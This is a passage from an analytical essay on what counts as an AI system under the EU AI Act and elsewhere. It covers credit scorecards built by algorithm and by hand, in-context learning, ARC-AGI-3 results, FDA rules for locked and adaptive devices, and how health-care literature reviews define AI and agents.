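MYCIN calculated numbers much as minimax does. It took the lowest certainty among a rule's conditions, while minimax takes the lowest score among the opponent's replies, and people had fixed both formulas in advance. This weakens the argument that minimax only calculates a number whereas an expert system draws a conclusion. A better defence of the guidelines is that the Commission wrote only that such systems "may" fall outside the definition, warned against applying it mechanically, and ruled out any exhaustive list of systems that are in or out. This makes the guidelines less contradictory, but also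 less useful to a developer who has to decide.

Chess programs would face no duties even if they were AI, but developers use the same technique for more serious purposes. A city might assign pupils to schools with a program that searches possible allocations and scores each one by criteria that officials wrote. The Act classes systems that determine access to education as high-risk, so the program looks like high-risk AI under paragraph 39 but like ordinary software under paragraph 48.

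The Commission mentions sorting as one of the operations knowledge-based systems use to reason, but it also excludes databases that "sort or filter data" from the definition. These passages are compatible if sorting counts only when a system uses it to draw conclusions from encoded knowledge, so the name of a technique doesn't determine whether a system meets the definition.

### Medical expert systems

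In paragraph 39, the Commission calls early expert systems for medical diagnosis a "prominent example" of knowledge-based AI. These systems encode the knowledge of several medical experts and draw conclusions from a patient's symptoms. MYCIN fits this description well. Paragraph 55, however, refers to "certain non-AI medical device expert systems", which cannot handle as much complexity as the AI in a self-driving car.

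The word "certain" allows both statements to be true. MYCIN chained several hundred rules and weighed uncertain evidence, while another medical device might contain a single rule that halves a dose if a patient's kidneys work poorly. The first could be AI and the second not. The guidelines don't state how many rules, or what kind of reasoning, a system needs to count as AI. Paragraph 55 describes non-AI systems as typically based on historical data, scientific data or predefined rules, but trained models are also based on historical data, and every expert system is based on predefined rules.

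Manufacturers of medical devices need a clearer answer on whether their software is an AI system. The AI Act classifies a device as high-risk if it is an AI system and EU product law requires an outside body to assess it. If the same device is not an AI system, it has to satisfy only the product law.

### Logistic regression

The main dispute about the guidelines concerns paragraph 42, which excludes systems used to improve mathematical optimisation, or to speed up and approximate "traditional, well established optimisation methods, such as linear or logistic regression methods". The Commission explains that "those models" can infer but do not go beyond basic data processing.

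This could exclude regression models themselves. It could also mean that regression is only an example of the established methods that an excluded system speeds up, in which case the paragraph does not settle whether a regression that predicts who will repay a loan is excluded. The grammar supports the second reading, but the explanation about "those models" supports the first.

Poretschkin gives two reasons why the paragraph is confusing. First, Recital 12 states that the capacity to infer goes beyond basic data processing, so a model cannot have that capacity without going beyond such processing. Second, fitting a regression is itself an optimisation because, like almost all machine learning, it looks for the weights with the smallest error. Fitting a regression usually has nothing to do with speeding up or approximating optimisation.

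In the Commission's example, a trained spam filter counts as AI. Fraud detection trained on labelled transactions also counts, and engineers can build either system with logistic regression. If paragraph 42 excludes regression, whether a spam filter counts as AI depends on the method its builder chose, which the Commission does not mention in its example.

The Commission treats use "in consolidated manner for many years" as one indication that a system performs only basic data processing. This makes the AI effect part of official guidance. Schuett replies that a written definition stays the same, but that does not help if long use counts against classifying a system as AI. The indication also fits badly with paragraph 39, since expert systems for medical diagnosis date from the 1970s.

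The drafting history does not settle whether logistic regression counts as AI under the Act. Poretschkin recounts that a compromise draft by the Council, which represents the member states, listed it as a machine learning technique in a recital. The final text has no such list. During the Commission's consultation, industry representatives doubted that logistic regression was AI. If they were right, the Act does not cover Level 1 of Poretschkin's scale, where data only set the numbers in a fixed formula, but it does if fitting those numbers is already a way of deriving a model from data.

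### The scorecard experiment

A credit scorecard is a table that assigns points to facts about an applicant, such as income or late payments. The lender adds up the points and uses the total to decide on the application. Poretschkin and Naeven built two scorecards from the same data, one largely by algorithm and one largely by hand, to find out where inference occurs.

Poretschkin and Naeven used Give Me Some Credit, a dataset of 150,000 borrowers from the competition site Kaggle. It has ten features for each borrower and shows whether they defaulted, meaning they fell more than 90 days behind on a payment. They discarded age and number of dependents for ethical reasons, leaving eight features. They built the scorecards on 70% of the records and tested them on the remaining 30%.

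Both scorecards follow the industry's usual steps. The builder divides each feature into intervals, called bins, and calculates a weight of evidence for each bin,

WoE = ln(p₀ / p₁),

where p₀ is the bin's share of all borrowers who did not default and p₁ is its share of all who did. For example, 13,999 of the 105,000 borrowers in the building data had a monthly income of at least 9,900. They made up 13.7% of the non-defaulters and 8.7% of the defaulters, so the weight of evidence is ln(0.137 / 0.087) ≈ 0.45. A positive value means lower risk than average. A logistic regression then fits a coefficient for each feature, and a scaling step converts the results into points, so that 20 extra points double the odds that the borrower will not default.

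The same constraints applied to both scorecards. Each bin had to contain at least 5% of the borrowers, including some who defaulted and some who did not. Risk also had to move in one direction from bin to bin, so that a higher income could never reduce an applicant's points. Missing incomes had their own bin and were exempt from this rule, as were zero values of some features.

For the tree-built scorecard, a decision tree set the bin boundaries by minimising entropy, as in the example with eight email messages. A program then added features one at a time, choosing the one that most improved average precision, a measure of how well a model picks out the rare defaulters. After each step it removed any feature that overlapped too much with the others, and it stopped when the gain in average precision fell below 0.002.

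For the hand-built scorecard, Poretschkin and Naeven started with bins that each held about the same number of borrowers. They studied tables of default rates and moved the boundaries by hand to increase each feature's information value,

IV = Σ (p₀ − p₁) ln(p₀ / p₁),

which is higher the better the bins separate defaulters from the rest. They dropped features if they could find no bins that met the constraints and made intuitive sense, and kept the remaining features with an information value of at least 0.02. Monthly income, for example, had a value of 0.072 with the initial bins. A logistic regression supplied the final coefficients.

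The scorecards were almost equally accurate. The tree-built scorecard had an AUROC of 0.8517 and the hand-built one 0.8502. AUROC, the usual measure, is the probability that a randomly chosen non-defaulter gets a better score than a randomly chosen defaulter, so guessing would give 0.5. Average precision differed slightly more, at 0.3737 for the tree-built scorecard and 0.3602 for the hand-built one. Poretschkin and Naeven consider average precision more reliable when defaults are rare, so the tree-built scorecard had a small advantage.

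Many of the points were also nearly the same.

| Fact about the applicant | Points, tree-built | Points, hand-built |
|---|---|---|
| No payment 30 to 59 days late | 8 | 8 |
| One such payment | −13 | −14 |
| Two or more | −28 | −29 |
| Any payment 90 days late | −36 | −35 |
| Monthly income of 3,200 | −5 | −2 |
| Monthly income of 4,000 | −3 | −2 |
| Monthly income of 12,000 | 6 | 5 |

An applicant who earns 4,000 a month and has paid late once, by 30 to 59 days, gets −16 points for these two facts on either scorecard. The largest gap in the table is three points, a difference of about 11% in the odds. The gap exists because the tree divided income into eight bins with boundaries such as 3,332.5, while the people chose five bins with boundaries at 3,000, 5,000, 7,000 and 10,000. The bins for late payments are the same on both scorecards, since late payments come in whole numbers and leave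 little choice of boundaries.

Poretschkin and Naeven nevertheless put the two scorecards at different levels. They assign each scorecard the highest level among its components. In the tree-built scorecard, the regression is Level 1, the automatic choice of features is Level 2, and the tree's construction of bins from data is Level 3a, the part of Level 3 that produces explicit rules. That scorecard is therefore at Level 3a. The hand-built scorecard is at Level 1, because people chose its bins and features and only the regression used data to set numbers.

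They also conclude that an assessor must examine the whole workflow. The tree alone is not an AI system, because it sorts incomes into bins and makes no prediction. An assessor who looked only at the final regression would wrongly place the tree-built scorecard at Level 1.

The dataset has fewer records and features than lenders typically use. Poretschkin and Naeven correctly reply that this does not affect their analysis of levels, but it does limit what can be concluded from the accuracy figures. Lenders often start with hundreds of candidate variables, and an automatic procedure might have a larger advantage with that many than with eight.

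### Similar scorecards with different legal status

If paragraph 42 excludes regression models, the tree-built scorecard is a high-risk AI system, provided it meets the Act's other criteria, and the hand-built scorecard is ordinary software. A lender using the tree-built scorecard has to manage risks, keep technical documentation and arrange human oversight under the Act. A lender using the hand-built scorecard has none of these duties, although its scorecard makes about as many mistakes and treats most applicants the same way. Lenders could therefore avoid the Act by setting boundaries by hand, with a small loss of accuracy.

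People who draw the line at learning can defend the difference as they did for the junk-mail tree, because someone at the second lender can give a reason for the boundary at 5,000, while nobody at the first lender chose 3,332.5. But the people who made the hand-built scorecard also moved boundaries to raise a statistic calculated from the data, which is close to doing the tree's work by hand. And on Poretschkin's account, boundaries set by experts remove the ability to infer, so a lender could run the tree and then enter the same numbers as its experts' judgement.

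A lender could argue that the Commission's performance test takes even the tree-built scorecard out of the Act. If a regression counts as a "basic statistical learning rule", then a basic rule performs nearly as well as the more elaborate scorecard, and the scorecard could be called simple prediction. This argument is weak, because a regression on several features does more than average past cases.

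Counting Level 1 as AI would treat these two scorecards alike, but the Act would still exclude a scorecard with similar points that an expert had assigned from experience, without fitting anything. Tomić and Štimac, whose work Sun and colleagues discuss, argue that the EU definition describes AI in concept but does not give regulators a practical test. They propose recognising an AI system by its decision model, data and interface. The two scorecards seem to have all three, but the expert's might too, so this test would probably extend the Act to some hand-written rules.

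Rejected applicants have some protection either way. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, summarised in EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25, DZI*, the Court of Justice held that an agency that only calculates a probability is still making an automated decision under data protection law if the bank deciding on the loan "draws strongly" on that probability. This test does not depend on whether AI produced the score, so it would cover both scorecards.

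The difference in status will have no practical effect for a while. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, postponed the high-risk duties for Annex III uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It also clarified a grace period that lets a high-risk system on the market before a cut-off date stay there without new obligations, as long as its design does not change significantly. A lender with an old tree-built scorecard may therefore have no new duties even if the scorecard counts as AI.

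### How practitioners apply the definition

There is little evidence on whether people can apply the definition in practice. In *Self-Service or Not?*, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2025) built a web tool that guides users through questions about the Act and then reports a system's risk category, and tested it with 78 employees of a company with more than 100,000 staff. Eleven practitioners each classified one of their own AI projects while sharing their screens with at least two researchers. The other 67 employees used the tool alone, and the researchers analysed their clicks and questionnaire answers.

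In the observed phase, users often found it hard to tell whether their system was an "AI system". This is a little surprising, because at least four of the 11 projects used generative AI, which the definition plainly covers. The researchers took notes and grouped recurring themes, but did not report how many people had this difficulty or with which projects.

The unobserved phase did not confirm that users found the definition difficult. Of the 67 users, 21 agreed that some questions had been difficult, and nine of them described trouble with a different question, which asks whether other EU product laws require an outside assessment. The tool's final explanations and examples, the kinds of help users opened most, may have made the definition easier. But the questionnaire did not check whether people answered correctly, so some may have misclassified their systems without noticing.

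The tool's wording could cause such mistakes. One question was whether a system "infers responses rather than following only fixed rules". The maker of a medical expert system might reasonably answer no and conclude that the Act does not apply, although such systems count as AI under paragraph 39 of the Commission's guidelines.

Schnitzer and colleagues collected all their data before the Commission published its guidelines in February 2025, so the study does not show whether the guidelines help. They expected some uncertainty to remain, because the Commission excludes systems for their "limited capacity" to analyse patterns but does not define the term.

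### The 2026 amendments and the Court of Justice

The 2026 amendments did not resolve this uncertainty. The European Parliament and Council rewrote the definition of safety components in Article 3, point 14, and added definitions of small and medium-sized companies, but left the definition of AI systems in point 1 unchanged. Participants in the observed phase of Schnitzer's study had also struggled with the term "safety component", and the legislators agreed that its old definition was not clear enough.

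The Court of Justice could settle the meaning of Article 3(1) but does not appear to have done so yet. The first case to raise the Act came from Bulgaria. According to Inside Global Tech's *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision making* (2025), a telecoms company was pursuing a customer over unpaid bills. The customer argued that the company's automatic fee calculation fell under Article 86 of the Act, which gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk AI.

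The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (2025) lists the 17 questions that the Sofia District Court referred in November 2024. One is whether customers have a right to know which algorithm calculates their invoices, and another is whether a judge can demand its source code. Several concern cancellation fees. None is about whether the billing program is an AI system under Article 3(1) of the Act, and the references to an "Article 3(1)" are to two consumer protection directives. The omission matters because, under the Commission's guidelines, a program that only applies a tariff to recorded usage would be basic data processing and so outside the definition.

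The same court sent another request about the same dispute in July 2025. In December 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union found the request manifestly inadmissible and did not rule on the substance, because the Bulgarian court had not given enough information about why it needed an answer (*Case C-502/25, YETTEL BULGARIA II*, 2026). Smith (2026), in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, argued in May 2026 that the original reference could not succeed on the basis of Article 86, at least not yet.

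The other Bulgarian case, a dispute between two insurers, comes closer to the definition. An expert prepared a report for the court with software that simulates a road accident from data the expert enters, according to MLex's *Bulgarian questions on ‘high-risk AI’ reach top EU court* (2026). The Sofia court asked whether a program that "generates automated outcomes or uses elements of artificial intelligence" is a high-risk AI system.

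A system can only be high-risk AI if it is AI, so a full answer would have to address the definition in Article 3(1). If the simulator only applies fixed equations to the speeds and distances the expert enters, it resembles basic data processing. If it searches for the collision that best explains the damage, it resembles the search methods in paragraph 39. But the Court could answer no without deciding whether the simulator is AI. As EU Law Radar points out, the relevant high-risk category covers systems intended for use by or on behalf of judicial authorities, and an expert witness is not a judicial authority.

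## Whether a system that no longer changes counts as adaptive

A credit scorecard stays the same from one applicant to the next until the lender builds a new one. Most trained models in use are also frozen. Their developers stop adjusting the parameters after testing, partly because test results hold only for the version tested, and partly because a model that learned from every user could pick up mistakes or be deliberately sabotaged. A definition of AI that required continued learning after release would therefore exclude most of today's AI, including typical language models.

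This question doesn't affect whether a system meets the EU definition of AI, because adaptiveness is optional in that definition, as paragraph 23 of the European Commission's guidelines confirms. Paragraph 22 describes adaptiveness as a self-learning capability that lets a system's behaviour change during use, so the same input may produce a different result.

Self-adjustment is not enough to make a system AI, since the optimisation aids excluded under paragraph 45 may tune themselves as they run. But adaptiveness still has some influence on the classification, because the Commission excludes systems partly for their limited capacity to adjust their output.

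Other definitions put more weight on continued learning. The UK's definition covers models that developers train only once, yet one literature review that adopted it took adaptivity to mean continual learning. Lassiter and Bent define the learning dimension of agents as the ability to use resources to perform tasks and to adjust to new conditions. Many of the measures they list for it, such as cost per task and the share of steps that repeat earlier ones, do not measure learning, and a frozen model can do well on them.

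### Four kinds of adaptation

If a mailbox owner starts buying from a new supplier and its invoices go to junk, a regression filter that updates its parameters in use could correct this. If b is −1 and the weight of "invoice" is 1.4, an invoice gets z = 0.4 and p = 0.60, and goes to junk. Overnight, the filter refits itself on the messages the owner has moved out of junk, and the weight falls to 0.6. The same invoice now gets z = −0.4 and p = 0.40, and stays in the inbox.

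An agent could keep a memory instead of changing its parameters. It might write a note that its owner wants invoices from a particular supplier, and read the note before sorting the next batch. The owner can correct or delete a note much more easily than a change spread over billions of parameters. But the note helps only if the agent finds it at the right moment. *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (2026) takes the strict view that this kind of memory is not true memory.

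The owner could also paste three labelled messages into a conversation with a language model and ask it to sort the rest the same way. In-context learning is when a model changes its behaviour because of examples or feedback within a session. The change disappears when the owner opens a new conversation without the examples.

Some authors also use "adaptation" for choosing different steps for different inputs. For example, the agent might open an attachment if there is one and otherwise search for an earlier thread. Lassiter and Bent describe a hierarchy of agent abilities in which adaptability means recognising that a first approach has failed and changing strategy. Handling one message this way need not change how the agent handles the next.

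| Kind of adaptation | What changes | How long it lasts | Can a hard-coded program do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updating parameters in use | The numbers in the model | Until the next update | Only by running a fitting procedure, which makes its behaviour learned |
| Keeping a memory | Stored notes or data | Until someone deletes them | Yes, for example with a list of blocked senders that grows when the owner clicks "junk" |
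| In-context learning | The examples or feedback in the input | For the session | Yes, for tasks its programmer foresaw |
| Choosing different steps | The path through the program | For that input | Yes, with any "if" statement |

A hard-coded program can learn from examples within a session in a modest way. For example, a least-squares routine given the pairs (1, 3), (2, 5) and (3, 7) fits the line y = 2x + 1 and predicts 9 for x = 4. Different pairs would give a different line, although the code stays the same. But the programmer decided that every answer would come from a straight line, while a language model can use examples for tasks that nobody listed in advance.

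The Commission's description of adaptiveness depends on what counts as "the same input". Anyone who calls an agent with notes adaptive should therefore state whether the notes and the earlier conversation are part of the system or part of its input.

### How in-context learning works

*Nested Learning* (2025) traces the term "in-context learning" to Brown and colleagues, who introduced the language model GPT-3 in 2020. They used it for a model's ability to work out and perform a new task from its context alone, using knowledge from its training. The context is everything the model receives as input, including instructions, examples and the conversation so far.

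Most language models are transformers, neural networks whose layers use a calculation called attention. When the model processes a word, attention compares it with each earlier position in the text, gives position i a relevance score sᵢ, and turns the scores into weights,

αᵢ = e^(sᵢ) / Σ e^(sⱼ).

The model then adds up the information vᵢ from those positions, weighted by αᵢ, to get Σ αᵢvᵢ. Training fixes how the model calculates the scores, but the scores depend on the prompt.

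Suppose the owner labels an invoice "blue", labels a party invitation and a parcel notice "green", and then adds another invoice. If attention scores the first invoice 2 and the other two messages 0, the weights are 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11, and the model strongly favours "blue". This single attention step resembles the nearest-neighbour filter, with the prompt as its store of old messages. Real models combine many such steps. Components called induction heads find an earlier occurrence of a pattern and copy what followed it, while others called function vector heads pass on a representation of the task that the examples demonstrate.

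Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, showed that reading a context is mathematically equivalent to a temporary change in the model's weights. In a simplified version, let a be the output of attention for the new message without the examples, a′ the output with them, and W the weights of the next layer. The layer computes Wa in one case and Wa′ in the other. Dropping the examples and using W + ΔW would give the same result as keeping them, if

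ΔW = W(a′ − a)aᵀ / (aᵀa).

With W = (2, 1), changing a = (1, 0) to a′ = (1, 2) raises the layer's output from 2 to 4. The formula gives ΔW = (2, 0), and the new weights (4, 1) applied to a also give 4.

The equivalence explains how frozen parameters can produce behaviour that looks like the result of further training. It is weaker evidence that the model has learned something, because each new message needs its own ΔW, whereas training produces one set of weights for all messages. Irrelevant text in the prompt would also change a′ and so have a ΔW too.

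### Whether models learn from examples or recall their training

A sceptic can argue that examples in a prompt only select a task the model already learned in training. Three messages labelled "junk" or "keep" may simply trigger ordinary spam filtering, which was common in its training data. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) accordingly separates two sources of error, selecting the wrong task and generalising badly from the examples, and relates both to the training data.

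One way to rule out recall is to test a model on classes that did not exist during training. *In-context learning emerges in chemical reaction networks without attention* (2026) does this with artificial data. In training, the model repeatedly sees examples from a fixed set of classes, so it could memorise which label belongs to which class. The test uses newly generated classes, each shown once in the context with its label. The labels are familiar but the classes are not, so the model cannot get the answer from its parameters. The paper's main finding, stated in its title, implies that attention is not the only way to learn in context.

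Results from language models are more mixed. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) used eight simple tasks in which the answers to the examples form a misleading pattern. In four tasks every example has the same answer, and in the other four the answers follow a sequence such as 1, 2, 3. The correct answer to the test question breaks the pattern, so a model has to perform the task rather than continue the pattern to get it right. The smaller model, OLMo3-7B, mostly continued the pattern, and its score on letter counting stayed near 0% throughout training. The larger OLMo3-32B performed the task more often, but it could suddenly lose this ability as training went on.

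*When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) measures what context contributes by deleting it and running the model again. If the correct label has a probability of 0.8 with three examples in the prompt and 0.5 without them, the examples contribute log₂(0.8/0.5) ≈ 0.68 bits. This method works for any model that outputs probabilities, but it cannot distinguish learning from recall, because reminding the model of a familiar task also raises the probability. The paper also compares reading a text with fine-tuning, which writes the text into the model's parameters through further training. If the text fits in the model's context, fine-tuning can add at most the information the model fails to use when reading it.

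These experiments support calling in-context learning a form of learning, at least for some models and tasks. A model can pick up a mapping that was not in its training data, although it learned how to do so in training. It may also copy a surface pattern instead of learning the mapping. A frozen model can therefore learn within a session without keeping anything afterwards.

### Intelligence as the acquisition of new skills

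The AI researcher François Chollet made learning during use central to a definition of intelligence in 2019. Chollet defined it as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill at tasks it was not prepared for. Skill alone proves little on this account, because developers can buy it with enough training data or hand-written rules. Deep Blue played superb chess, but its engineers had supplied the knowledge. In a much simplified form of Chollet's formula, success at a task contributes

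GD / (P + E),

where GD is how hard it is to generalise to the task from what the system has already met, P is the system's prior knowledge and E is the experience it needed. The formula does not refer to parameters, so a frozen model can score well if it picks up new skills from its context.

The ARC-AGI tests apply this idea. In the first two versions, a system sees a few pairs of coloured grids that follow an unstated rule and must produce the output for a new grid. The third version consists of small turn-based games without instructions, in which the system must discover the goal by acting. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people could solve all of the games, while the best AI systems scored below 1% in March 2026.

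By September the best system had almost a full score. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by the foundation that runs the tests, reports that the model scored 62.7% with the standard harness, the software that runs a model through the test, and 99.9% with another. The standard harness let the model carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The other also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves and compressed long conversations. With it, the model used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. Neither harness changed the model's parameters, so the difference came from what the system could retain during a game.

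OpenAI had found the same effect with an older model in July. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in the official harness, which discarded its reasoning after every action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the higher score to keeping the reasoning and summarising old context. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that it leaves out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. It now reports scores from both the standard harness and providers' own. In the 2026 results, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with its provider's harness and 70.3% with the standard one, where Claude Fable 5.2 led with 81.2% (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026). The same article credits part of the year's progress to test-time adaptation, in which a system adjusts to the puzzle it is solving, sometimes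 by updating its parameters.

GPT-6 Astra also turned its discoveries into rules. In another set-up, where it could run its own code, it wrote a program to navigate a maze game, then added programs to handle combat and moving guards when it encountered them. It checked its predictions against what happened in the game. The programs look like ordinary rule-based software, but their rules are not hard-coded in the sense used here, because no person wrote them before the system ran.

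A system can give a correct answer without having acquired the skill behind it. *PotARCin* (2026) gave models ARC-AGI-1 training tasks and added five further tests of each task's rule (definition, classification, generation, editing and inversion). GPT-5.4, at a low reasoning setting, produced the right grid 84.2% of the time but passed all five tests on only 46.6% of tasks. If its successes on the five tests had been independent, that figure would have been 34.0%, so it grasped some rules as a whole. Newer models may do better.

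*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that the tests may measure aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle rather than general intelligence, and notes that scores on different versions are not directly comparable. ARC Prize accepts part of this criticism. It does not consider GPT-6 Astra's result proof of human-level general ability, because the games have fixed mechanics and closed goals, unlike most real situations. The results are still strong evidence that a system with frozen parameters can adapt to unfamiliar tasks within a session.

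### Locked and adaptive medical devices

In a 2019 proposal on medical devices, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) distinguished locked from adaptive algorithms. A locked algorithm does not change with use and gives the same result each time it receives the same input, while an adaptive one changes its behaviour through a defined learning process. The FDA regards both as AI.

Adaptive algorithms are hard to regulate under device law because, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains, the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to remain largely the same. Later changes may require a new submission. The 2019 proposal therefore introduced the predetermined change control plan, in which a manufacturer describes future modifications. If the FDA authorises the plan together with the device, the manufacturer can make those modifications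 without a new submission.

The FDA issued its current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in August 2025, replacing a version from December 2024. A plan has three parts: a description of the modifications, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their impact. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* stresses that a plan is "not blanket permission for autonomous learning".

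Fibresolve, a system that helps doctors diagnose a lung-scarring disease, shows the difference between a device that learns and one that its maker updates. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes how the manufacturer retrained the locked model under an authorised plan. The new version had to meet the same targets as the original for sensitivity and specificity (the shares of sick and healthy patients it classifies correctly). The test data could not include patients from the training data, and the manufacturer also compared the two versions on subgroups of patients. Fibresolve gives different results after the update, but it did not adapt in use, because people decided when to retrain it and whether to release the new version.

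The FDA's list of AI-enabled devices had 1,614 entries on 5 September 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA AI medical device authorization pathways*, although the FDA warns that the list is not comprehensive. Patryk Dabek and colleagues found that most makers of AI-enabled devices do not use predetermined change control plans (PCCPs), according to Eglovitch (2026), *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. A commercial estimate, repeated in IntuitionLabs' *FDA approved AI medical devices list*, is that 10.2% of new clearances included a plan by 2025. These figures do not show how many devices are adaptive, since a plan may cover a locked device like Fibresolve.

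The EU's AI Act has a similar arrangement for high-risk systems. A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, which checks that a system meets the Act's requirements, unless the provider described the change during the original assessment. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how detailed this description must be. Under these rules, a system's adaptiveness matters a good deal to its manufacturer's duties.

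The medical categories concern changes to a model and do not fit language models neatly. A hospital assistant with frozen parameters could still learn from a doctor's corrections during a consultation, or keep notes on a patient for the next one. The assistant is locked, apart from any randomness in its answers, if the notes count as input, and adaptive if they count as part of the device.

### Which kind of adaptation each position needs

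If AI is defined as software that learns instead of following written rules, a system that stops changing after release still counts as AI, because it learned during training. The EU definition does not require adaptation after release either. People who want to keep expert systems in the category on historical grounds do not require learning at any stage, so MYCIN qualifies even though its rules are fixed.

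Researchers who judge a system by how it acts while it runs require it to choose its steps based on what it finds. Any "if" statement does this, so they must also specify how much of the choice the programmer may list in advance. To pass the stricter adaptation test of Kenton and colleagues, a system must change its policy when its actions start to have different effects. An agent with frozen parameters could pass by learning from its context or notes, if the tester counts those as part of the agent.

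Chollet's account requires a system to acquire skill during use, but does not specify whether the skill must be stored in parameters, notes or the context. A definition that requires continual learning is the most restrictive, because what the system learns has to last beyond the session. The system therefore needs updated parameters or, on a more generous reading, a lasting memory, so in-context learning alone is not enough.

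An assessor can often find out whether a system changes through stored notes or updated parameters by sending it the same message several times before and after a week of use, each time in a new session. If the answers have changed by more than the usual variation, and the developer has not updated the software, the assessor can delete the stored notes and send the message again. A return to the old answers suggests that the notes caused the change, while answers that stay changed suggest updated parameters.

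## How published reviews draw the line, and what it does to their findings

Reviewers of published studies can seldom run a test like that, so they have to judge a system from what its developers wrote, using a rule set before they started reading. Nine reviews published in 2026, all on health care or health research, use very different rules. Three separate AI from other software, and the other six separate agents from other AI.

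### Learning, rules or the authors' label

Harasgama and colleagues looked at tools that automate evidence synthesis, which involves finding, screening and combining published studies. They searched 7,841 database records and a few other sources, and included 222 articles. They interpreted the UK definition, which tests for adaptivity and autonomy, to mean that AI can "continually learn" and can make decisions without a person's intent or oversight. They excluded tools that were not AI and tools they were unsure about.

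Many of the included tools do not fit that wording. Seventy articles studied OpenAI's GPT models or ChatGPT, which are frozen models. Another 69 studied only traditional machine learning, such as RCT Tagger, a classifier trained in advance to estimate whether a paper reports a randomised trial. Abstrackr, an older screening tool, fits better because it reorders the unread abstracts as a reviewer marks others relevant or irrelevant. If Harasgama and colleagues had required continual learning, they would have kept Abstrackr but dropped ChatGPT, and they would have missed one of their main findings, a steep rise in research on general-purpose language models in 2024.

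The condition about oversight causes a similar problem. Most of the articles concern screening titles and abstracts, and a tool that ranks abstracts for a person to read decides nothing on its own. Harasgama and colleagues recommend that such tools assist researchers, not replace them. In practice, they seem to have counted a tool as AI if it had learned its behaviour from data at any time. That criterion is workable and closer to the UK text, but another team that followed the printed definition would pick different articles.

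Two reviews disagree on whether rule-based software counts as AI. Bogner and colleagues, who studied what helps or hinders AI decision support in real clinics, defined AI as software that perceives, synthesises and infers in a humanlike way. They stated that this definition covers rule-based techniques and included "rule-based" in their search terms. Five of the 13 studies they included concern systems without machine learning, such as a program from 2004 that supported the treatment of high blood pressure at three medical centres. They also excluded "non-AI" decision support, though it is hard to see which computerised advice that would exclude if rules count as AI.

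Alhomoud (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in pharmacy practice in the Middle East*, excluded conventional rule-based decision support and ordinary pharmacy automation, and counted a technology as AI if the study explicitly described it as AI, AI-enabled or AI-assisted. Bogner and colleagues included five studies without machine learning. Going by titles alone, Alhomoud's rule would keep only the two with "artificial intelligence" in the title.

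Relying on the label "AI" suits Alhomoud's question. Fourteen of the 15 included studies are surveys of pharmacists, mostly about their attitudes, and their attitudes to "AI" depend on the questionnaire using that word. The label is less suitable for finding out what technology pharmacists use. Alhomoud included a survey of 430 pharmacists in the United Arab Emirates about AI-driven robots that dispense, package and label medicines, but would have excluded a study of an ordinary machine that does the same job. Eight of the studies asked about AI in general. When 78.3% of the pharmacists in a Saudi survey reported having used AI tools at work, some may have been thinking of a rule-based program that checks for drug interactions.

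### All the features, or any one of them

The reviews of agents differ most over whether a system needs every feature on a list or just one. *Artificial intelligence agents in healthcare research* (Njei, Al-Ajlouni and colleagues, 2026) included only systems built around a large language model that plans, acts and corrects itself in a loop. Each system needed a planning module, a memory for intermediate results and a component that can call outside tools. The review excluded rule-based multi-agent systems, in which several programs work together according to written rules.

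Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare*, asked for only one of four properties:

- steps that depend on intermediate results;
- calls to outside tools or databases, made as the system runs;
- memory that lasts from one step to the next;
- several modules or roles that divide the work between them.

Njei and colleagues kept 43 of the 1,070 records they found (4%), while Xu and colleagues kept 223 of 1,106 (20%). Their inclusion rules do not explain the whole difference, because the teams searched different databases and may have had different amounts of irrelevant material to discard. But a rule that requires every feature on a list can never admit more systems than a rule that requires at least one of them.

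Search terms can also narrow a definition. None of the four properties that Xu and colleagues list involves language models, and a planning program from the 1990s could have several of them. But their query returned only papers that mentioned large language models or foundation models (large models that developers adapt to many tasks). Njei and colleagues searched from 2015 onwards, but because they required a language model, the oldest study in their table dates from 2024 and 36 of the 43 are from 2025. Research on agents has grown, but such a search could hardly have found anything from 2016.

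Even a consistently applied inclusion rule may divide a continuum. *Explainable Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (Collaco, Prabha and colleagues, 2026) required autonomous, goal-directed execution with either several reasoning steps or a division of the task into parts. Of the 72 papers read in full, the team excluded 27 for lacking agentic features and kept nine. The systems in those nine papers still differed in how autonomous they were and how much they used tools, and the team described them as a spectrum.

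Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Ethical Risks of Medical AI Agents and a Governance Framework*, kept borderline material and sorted their 58 sources into three tiers: 12 with core evidence on agents, 24 on closely related systems such as medical chatbots, and 22 on policy, law and ethics. A source belongs to the core tier if its system shows at least one agentic capability from a list that includes memory, tool use and "multimodal integration" (combining different kinds of data, such as images and text). Read literally, this rule would include a fixed model that combines tissue images with genetic data to predict survival, although such a model never chooses a step. Li and colleagues probably did not intend this, since elsewhere they describe a medical agent as pursuing an objective with some autonomy.

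Coding each feature separately avoids some of these problems. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic systems in computational pathology*, reviewed systems that analyse digital images of tissue slides. They coded each system yes, partial or no on three dimensions:

- Dynamic control flow means that the system's steps change in response to intermediate findings.
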